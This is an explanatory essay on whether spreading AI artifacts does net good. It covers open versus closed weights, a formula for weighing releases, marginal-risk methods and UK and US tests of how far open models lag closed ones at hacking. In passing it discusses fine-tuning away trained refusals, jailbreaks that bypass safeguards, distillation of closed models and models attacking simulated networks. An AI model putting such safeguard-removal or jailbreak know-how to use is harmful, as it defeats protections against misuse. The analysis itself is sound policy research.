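# Is the spread of AI beneficial or harmful on balance? How the answer depends on what is shared

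## What AI diffusion is and why its value is disputed

AI diffusion is the spread of the products of AI research and development, such as trained models, datasets, code and methods, to people and organisations that do not have them. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether it does more good than harm. They often argue about it as one thing, although the products are very different.

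Suppose one laboratory publishes a program that asks a chatbot thousands of trick questions and lists the ones that draw out dangerous answers. Another publishes measurements of how particular mutations change a virus's ability to infect human cells, in a format that a model can learn from. Both are free to download and can't be recalled. Most people who want the testing program have a chatbot to test, and a malicious user gets little from it beyond a list of weak spots. The virus data could speed up work on vaccines, but it could also help the rare person who wants a virus that spreads better, and one such person might do enough damage to outweigh a great deal of useful research. A single answer to whether "sharing AI" is good would average over these two cases and describe neither accurately.

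### What counts as diffusion

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, defines terms for discussing how AI spreads. It is a set of case studies of how other developers came to have models like GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had described in 2020. Cottier calls any product of AI research or development an artifact, including trained models, the code that trained them, datasets and algorithms. Know-how that exists only in people's heads, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, is not an artifact. Diffusion happens when an actor (a company, a state or a single person) acquires an artifact that another actor already had. Cottier deliberately uses "acquires" loosely, to include getting something that does roughly the same job as the original. A company that reads how a competitor built a model and then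 trains its own equivalent has therefore acquired the artifact, even without copying any files.

The simplest route is open publication, where the makers put the artifact online or let someone else do it. In a leak, someone who has the artifact, perhaps under an agreement to keep it private, makes it public without the makers' permission. Theft covers hacking and espionage. In extortion, one actor threatens another into handing the artifact over.

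Other routes require the recipient to redo some of the work. Replication means training a new model from scratch on the same design until it performs about as well as the original. Cottier allowed a difference of up to two percentage points on the tests available for both models, and admitted that this figure was somewhat arbitrary. In incremental research, a team makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. Cottier counted this as diffusion even though the result is not strictly the same artifact, partly because a team that can improve on a result could probably have reproduced it.

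Teams also sometimes reach the same result independently, which Cottier called multiple discovery. This can make secrecy much less valuable, because withholding a finding prevents very little if rivals will soon make the same one.

Many people use "diffusion" to mean the share of people who use AI, which is better called adoption. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put this share at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's estimates, explains that they count people who used a generative AI product in the period. Microsoft's figure could double through new accounts with existing services, without anyone new possessing a model. It would also stay the same if one government stole the most capable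 model in the world, although that would be a very consequential kind of diffusion.

### Having a model and using one

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model's output is good. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites the models behind ChatGPT and Claude as examples of closed models.

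Some cases fall between the two. In 2022, Meta let researchers download its model OPT-175B only after approving them. A model with open weights is also not necessarily open source. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the software foundation Mozilla, checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Users can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

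People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a new purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning matters to the dispute because it can also undo some of the safeguards that developers put in place against misuse. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the service around the model, such as filters that screen questions about hacking or biological weapons, and staff who can close an account. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters or the staff. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model so that it complies with harmful requests, according to *Media Monitor*.

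Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has conceded that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or staging a request to evade the restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and monitors traffic to detect and stop those that succeed. Such monitoring requires the provider to see what users do, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

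The same statement shows how completely a provider can withdraw a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that this was the first export control to target specific AI models, and that the two models have similar technical foundations. Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 with extra restrictions and limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. A developer can set and change such terms only while it keeps the weights private.

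Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If Anthropic had put Fable 5 online for download, the June order could have stopped further downloads from its site but would not have affected the copies already on other people's machines.

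The same episode can also support the opposite conclusion. Customers lost a working tool in one evening, for a reason Anthropic disputed, and a customer with a copy of the weights would have kept it. A local copy can also work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

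However, using a model and having it are not always easy to distinguish. A customer can train another model on a closed model's answers, which developers call distillation, and so gain some of its ability without access to its weights. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling the closed model Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. If the accusation is right, some of Fable 5's abilities went first to a rival and then to anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K3.

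### What else a recipient needs

Artifacts are useful only in combination with other things. Cottier names four inputs to AI development. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, and also the chips that do it. Data is the material a model learns from, and both its quality and quantity matter. Algorithmic insights are better training procedures, or a better understanding of how to use existing ones. Talent means people with the skill to make the other inputs work.

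These inputs spread very differently. Datasets and insights can be copied at almost no cost. Rethink Priorities estimates that one published finding, about how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold. Chips can't be copied this way, and talent spreads only when people move or teach others. A new training method is therefore worth most to an organisation that already has the chips and engineers, while finished weights are worth most to everyone else, because the developer has already paid for the training. Cottier estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a GPT-3-like model on their own, when only well-funded companies and their partners had managed to build one.

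### The dispute, and Cottier's tentative verdict

Most of the public dispute in 2026 is about open-weight models. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more of them, and published a statement supporting open AI that 77 organisations signed. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution, but replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Fierce Network. Both men have money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands.

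China's government has not settled the matter either. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security and "controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks that observers who heard only the call for openness have misread Xi, and that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance the two.

Cottier had asked the question more broadly, about artifacts of every kind, and was particularly worried about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Diffusion could bring such systems sooner and give more actors access to them, any of whom might misuse them or lose control of them. Cottier weighed these risks against several benefits. Outsiders with access to artifacts can scrutinise the leading developers. Researchers outside the big companies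 can use realistic models and data to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. More people can also build defences.

Cottier did not claim a thoroughly reasoned conclusion about the balance between these. Cottier's best guess was that diffusion under the publication habits of 2022 would do net harm, for two reasons. More actors were working to improve and apply AI's capabilities than to scrutinise it or make it safe, so an artifact available to anyone would mostly speed up work on capabilities. Causing harm with AI also seemed easier than detecting and stopping that harm, though Cottier presented this as an intuition. Cottier rated the study's lessons for governance at low to medium confidence, and wrote that many of the main conclusions rested on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence.

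Both reasons are weaker for some artifacts than for others. The number of capability researchers is a good reason to worry about a faster training method, which all of them can use, but a poor reason to worry about a tool for finding dangerous behaviour in models. Whether attack beats defence must also depend on the target, since a software company can release a fix overnight and no one can do that for the human immune system. Cottier was weighing effects on catastrophic risk, so the verdict leaves out everyday benefits like those to the farmer with the cassava leaf. Someone who gives weight to such benefits could accept both of Cottier's reasons and still reach a different conclusion.

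The guess also depended on publication habits staying as they were, and they have since moved in two directions. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more closed. By October 2026, the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, while open models trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*.

The proposal that came with the guess has aged better. Cottier proposed differential diffusion, which means speeding up the spread of artifacts that do net good and slowing the spread of those that do net harm. Cottier did not want to stop diffusion altogether, even if that were possible. Tools that make it easier to follow good practice when releasing a model were one example of artifacts to spread faster. To help decide which to slow, Cottier ranked artifacts by the potential harm of publishing them, with algorithmic insights at the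 top, then training data, models, software tools and training code. For large new datasets, Cottier suggested "structured access", under which the owner keeps the data but lets others train models on it.

That ranking comes from language models, whose training data is mostly enormous collections of text, so it shouldn't be used to infer how dangerous a small table of virus measurements is. Differential diffusion means judging each artifact separately, and Cottier left open which ones should be shared and which restricted. Two properties narrow that judgement: what the artifact lets a new holder do, and whether the sharer can take it back if the judgement turns out wrong.

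| What the sharer passes on | What a new holder can do with it | Can the sharer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, train away its refusals | No; the sharer can only stop further downloads from its own site |
| Dataset | Train or fine-tune any number of models on it | No, unless the owner keeps the data and only lets others train on it |
| Method or algorithmic insight | Build a better model, or an equal one with less compute, given chips and skilled staff | No; readers cannot unlearn it |
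| Training code | Save weeks or months of engineering | No |
| Safety-testing tool | Look for faults in a model; study what the test looks for | No, though the maker can replace it with a newer version |
| Use of a closed model through a service (the weights stay put) | Give the model tasks within the provider's limits; collect its answers | Yes, within hours; the answers already collected stay with the user |

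## How to work out the net effect of sharing an artifact

The net effect of sharing an artifact is the difference between a future in which its owner shares it today and one in which the owner keeps it back. An artifact that is kept back rarely stays secret for good, because usually another team builds something equivalent or a copy leaks. A better baseline than the permanent secrecy people often assume is therefore a future in which the same people get an equivalent after a delay of L months. Sharing now gives them L extra months with the artifact, and the effect of sharing is whatever they do with it in those months, good or bad.

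L can be short for reasons the owner doesn't control. Other teams may make the same discovery independently, and outsiders can rebuild an artifact once they know it is possible. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their copy to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

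An equivalent has to give the same people roughly the same abilities. A closed model with the same test scores is not quite an equivalent of downloadable weights, because the provider can still police its use. If only the closed model exists, the period L has not ended.

### A simple formula

With that baseline, the sum is short:

**Net effect = L × (b − h + s) + K**

Here b is the monthly benefit of the extra legitimate use, h is the expected monthly harm from the extra misuse, and s is the monthly harm that defenders avert by using the artifact. K covers effects that outlast the L months, such as a company that would not otherwise exist or skills that a criminal group keeps. All of these must be in the same unit, so anyone who uses the formula has to decide how many saved working hours make up for an injury.

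The numbers below are invented and only show how the sum behaves.

| Invented case | b | h | s | L | K | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general language model | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 × 9 = +54 |
| The same model, plus a 0.1% monthly chance of a disaster costing 10,000 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 × −1 = −6 |
| A pathogen dataset | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 24 | 0 | 24 × −6.5 = −156 |

In the second row, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 adds 10 to the expected monthly harm, which turns a clear gain into a small loss. But the disaster would not happen in more than 99% of such six-month periods, and the release would look like a success worth 54.

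When K is zero, L changes the size of the result but never its sign. If an equivalent of the pathogen dataset were only one month away, the net harm from sharing the dataset would be 6.5 instead of 156. So if an artifact "was coming out anyway", the benefits of releasing it shrink in the same proportion as the harms, though people who defend a release this way seldom mention that the benefits shrink too.

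Lasting effects can change whether the net effect is positive or negative. Suppose the language model in the first row also does lasting damage of 30. Its net effect is still positive with a six-month lead (+24), but negative with a three-month lead (−3), because the monthly gains have less time to offset the damage.

The formula also assumes that every month is alike. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a more elaborate model for open-weight releases, with a window in which defenders get access first. Benefits flow at one rate during the window and at another after general release. The model subtracts a yearly loss from delay and the harm done before and after release, and it discounts later years. As the window shrinks to zero, the result approaches that of releasing at once with safeguards. The short formula leaves all this out, but it is easier to challenge.

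### Different recipients, different sums

A single total can hide large differences between recipients. With the pathogen dataset's invented numbers, if vetted vaccine laboratories account for 80% of the benefit, 10% of the harm and 40% of the averted harm, sharing with them alone is worth +26.4 over 24 months. Everyone else accounts for −182.4, which brings the total to the −156 in the table. The owner could get the gain without the loss by sharing only with the laboratories, provided the data stays there. If the chance of an immediate leak to everyone were above about one in seven, the expected loss would exceed the gain.

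L also differs between groups. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. Publication makes the most difference to them. A well-funded intelligence agency may already have the knowledge, so its L is close to zero, while someone with no training can't use it. Who falls in the zone depends on the artifact. A new scientific insight matters most to strong teams that had nearly discovered it. Code matters more to weaker teams, since a strong team could write it from the paper.

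These groups also affect one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor who might misuse an open-weight model: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. An ordinary user can't retrain a large model to remove its refusals, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The harm from ordinary users therefore depends on what more skilled groups publish.

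### Estimating the extra misuse

The hardest entry to fill in is usually h. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for assessing it based on marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), high-level consensus had formed by January 2025 around judging openness this way. The report also acknowledges that a release may lower a risk.

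The procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

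Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to two threats and got opposite answers. One threat was attackers using models to find security flaws in software automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders had layered protections and paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In February 2024, they rated the added risk as low, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

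The other threat was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, which also predated open models. People had used Photoshop for it, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated over 100,000 such images of women. But anyone could now fine-tune an open image model on a specific person and pass the tuned model to people with no technical skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable. They saw more promise in acting against models tailored for abuse and the distribution of the images.

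The procedure also helps explain why people who argue about open models talk past each other. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not cover whether the same information is on the internet. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open models have made anything worse.

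The steps give an estimate of h and some of what is needed to estimate s, but they don't cover b. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and can't deal with dangers no one has thought of. Their verdict on intimate imagery therefore doesn't address whether anyone should have released image models.

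A new holder of weights can alter them, so the relevant h is that of the most dangerous version someone could make. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI measured what they could do after hostile fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave extra importance to the change relative to existing technology, because the company could do so little after release. It compared the altered models with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that had not undergone hostile fine-tuning, which should, if anything, overstate the added danger. The altered models stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.

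### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe examine the balance between h and s. They wrote after the GPT-2 episode, when several teams used arguments from computer security to defend publishing similar text generators. The teams argued that attackers would build the generators anyway, that secrecy doesn't work, and that defenders need to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when those arguments hold.

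The effect on attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. It also depends on whether they could use it. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment. Attackers can also learn from defensive work, for example by studying a detector to evade it.

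The same two questions apply to defenders. If attackers would soon find a weakness but the system's owners would not, publishing it adds little harm and a lot of protection. If the main defender is a large platform with its own AI researchers, it may well have found the problem already, and publishing adds less protection. The defensive value also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

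Software flaws do well on nearly all these counts. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well find the same one without help. These are reasonable grounds for publishing a flaw, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare the fix.

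Biology is different because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. Publishing how to make such a virus more dangerous gives defenders little they can act on. Even when a vaccine is possible, defenders have to develop it, manufacture it and vaccinate millions of people.

The contrast extends beyond computers and living things. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The discovery took few resources to exploit, but the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

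Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to look more like the locks than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

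This conclusion covers only −h + s. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out economic growth, scientific progress and everything else in b, and accept that these could outweigh a loss of security. Their conclusion is also about AI research in general, and the factors lead to different results for different artifacts. For example, the software flaws that a shared model finds can be fixed quickly, but there is no similarly quick fix for the harm a shared virus dataset could enable.

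### How small steps add up

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline used to measure it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes inconsistent baselines across the industry and warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose a company accepts any release that raises monthly harm by less than 1 unit over the best model already available. Twelve successive releases that each add 0.9 units would all pass, and together they would add 10.8. If the company used a fixed baseline instead, the second release would fail because it would bring the total increase to 1.8. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with the previous open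 release as a "slippery slope".

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the same complaint more bluntly. A developer can get any increase in risk past the test by splitting it into smaller ones. Small increases from different developers also add up, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

The arithmetic is sound, since the twelve small increases add up to the correct total of 10.8. The error is to assume that each increase is acceptable because it is small, and never add them up. The full formula is less vulnerable to this error because it tests whether a release does more good than harm. If each of the twelve releases passes that test when compared with the situation after the previous release, then all twelve together pass it too.

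The net effect is harder to work out when several parties share responsibility for a harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness. If each mine is compared with the other four, none appears to have done harm, even though together they caused the cancer.

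AI companies have begun to reason similarly. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to their competitors' models when judging marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

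Williams and colleagues point out that when one dangerous model is already available, a second adds no risk of misuse only if criminals know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Even then, the second model can add accidental harm, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more damage with more users.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related excuse, that another group will soon publish the same work. They suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose several laboratories hold data equivalent to the pathogen dataset, and each expects another to publish within a month. Each sets L at 1 and estimates the harm of publishing at 6.5. If they all held back, L would be 24, so the harm of their collective decision to publish is 156. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly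 warns that when companies count their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

Still, one laboratory can't make the others hold back. If it withholds and they publish, it has prevented only the month of harm it had calculated. It seems best to work out the sum twice, once with the L implied by rivals' actual behaviour and once with the L that a common rule would produce. A large gap between the results is a reason to seek an agreement. Both versions should include independent discovery by attackers, because no agreement among publishers would prevent it.

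### Disasters too rare to measure

For common harms, people can estimate h from experience. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk before language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This can work for fraud, which happens constantly, but there is no historical frequency for pandemics started with the help of a shared dataset.

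Waiting for data does not help much either. To be 95% confident that the monthly chance of a disaster is below 0.1%, we would need about 250 years without one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not be taken as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but a few years without a disaster would barely help us tell whether the chance of one is low enough for the invented language model to do more good than harm.

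A made-up probability can also be used to argue against sharing any artifact. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even a small chance of it makes a program for diagnosing crop disease look too risky to share. A disaster should therefore count against sharing only if there is a concrete account of who would cause it and how the artifact would help them, which is the first step of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure. The sum should then include only the increase in the disaster's probability, measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The sum must also include disasters that sharing might prevent, such as a natural outbreak that researchers contain sooner because they have the data.

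When no one can defend a specific probability of disaster, it helps to calculate the probability at which the expected harm would equal the gain from sharing. Sharing the language model in the first row brings a gain of 9 a month, so a disaster that does 10,000 in harm would cancel that gain if its monthly chance were 0.09%. Experts who can't agree on the true chance may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.09%.

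### Releases that no one can undo

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, which is why Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional." Waiting therefore has a value that the formula leaves out, because a developer who waits can still choose whether to release the model after learning more.

Suppose the owner of the invented language model thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safe and would do 9 units of good a month, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and would do 20 units of harm a month. If an equivalent model will arrive in six months, releasing this one now does 19.2 units of good on average. If the owner first spent two months finding out whether the model is safe, two months of benefit would be lost, but a dangerous model would never be released, and the average would rise to 28.8. If the testing took four months, the average would be only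 14.4, and releasing at once would be better.

The result changes if the owner can withdraw the model. On the same numbers, offering it through a service during the two months of testing, and withdrawing it if it proved dangerous, would be worth 35.2. Waiting is worthwhile here because the release is irreversible. Uncertainty alone would be a reason to start and watch closely.

Waiting has this value only if someone is learning in the meantime. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), discussing economic models of irreversible choices, explains why people may wait too long. Whoever goes first bears the risk while everyone else gets the information, so each person would rather see how others fare. If every developer waited for someone else to release first, they would all lose the benefits and learn very little.

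Withholding can also do irreversible harm. An owner may change its mind after a year, but that won't help a patient who died for want of a treatment that researchers would have found sooner. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which scientists who used them can no longer repeat their own experiments. Customers may also have built their businesses around a single provider by the time an alternative appears. Avoiding these harms is a lasting benefit of sharing and belongs in K. An owner who considers only that release is permanent will wait too long.

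Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, so a government that reviews each model separately may wait too long even if each decision seems reasonable at the time.

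## How fast AI artifacts spread, and by what routes

Researchers have measured the delay L mostly for language models, as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an equally capable open-weight model. The delay was about two years for GPT-3, which was released in 2020. In 2026 it has been between two and eight months, depending on which models the researchers compared and what they tested.

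### GPT-3 and the two-year wait

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Cottier, working for Rethink Priorities, traced what happened next through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they learned by predicting the next word, took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better. The other two were clearly weaker, but Cottier found them interesting for other reasons.

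Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it published nothing about it for another year. Meta released a deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, after 23 months, and only to researchers it approved. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 across fourteen tests. The independent research collective EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed. Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, almost thirty months after GPT-3's publication, there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

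The biggest obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was the cost of compute. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that all the compute for the project, including trial and error, cost $49 million. The second biggest obstacle was expertise. A core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training very large models. Data was a minor expense, at about $660,000 for the raw text. Both main obstacles had shrunk by 2022. Meta's final training run cost around $1.7 million, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI.

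Google and DeepMind already had the chips and staff to build a model like GPT-3. They lacked only the knowledge that it was worth building, which they learned from GPT-3's success. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI and its researchers had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

These estimates are rough. Many span a factor of ten, and they come from a few models of one kind, which Cottier studied mostly between April and August 2022. The case studies also leave out leaks and theft, which didn't seem to have been involved.

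### The British test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since measured the delay directly for one dangerous skill, hacking. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from earlier months. The results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. It grades the tasks by who could do them: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and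 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models also attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

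AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been more than seven months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

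AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls in a network, it is also hard to tell whether it doesn't know how to do the next step or can't keep a long plan going. The networks have no defenders to notice an intruder, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

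The most important caveat was that GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. Its result therefore didn't show that open models would catch up with the new ones equally fast. By the end of the year, open models had made up much of the difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held".

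### Why the measured lag varies

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. Opus 4.6 was four months older. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software engineering, science and mathematics too, and across all of these GLM-5.2 was only level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

CAISI combines the results of different tests using a method that psychologists developed for comparing students. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and can then identify which earlier model had about the same ability as a newer one.

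How open models compare with closed ones depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of problems in the style of high-school mathematics competitions, and the closed model Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train their models on its questions.

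Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the best American models depend on the tests used. It was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using a set of tests fixed in advance, some of them private. AISI's short hacking tasks had given a gap of five months. CAISI's figure is the best guide to V4-Pro's general ability, because DeepSeek had an incentive to report the tests on which its model did well.

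Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, had the most uneven results. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at building the visible part of websites and ranked above Opus 4.8 for general text, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI reported its results on the cyberattack test "The Last Ones" in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

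The institutes also asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes didn't convert these results into months of lag. Still, a criminal in July 2026 would have noticed a large lag, though a web designer might have noticed none.

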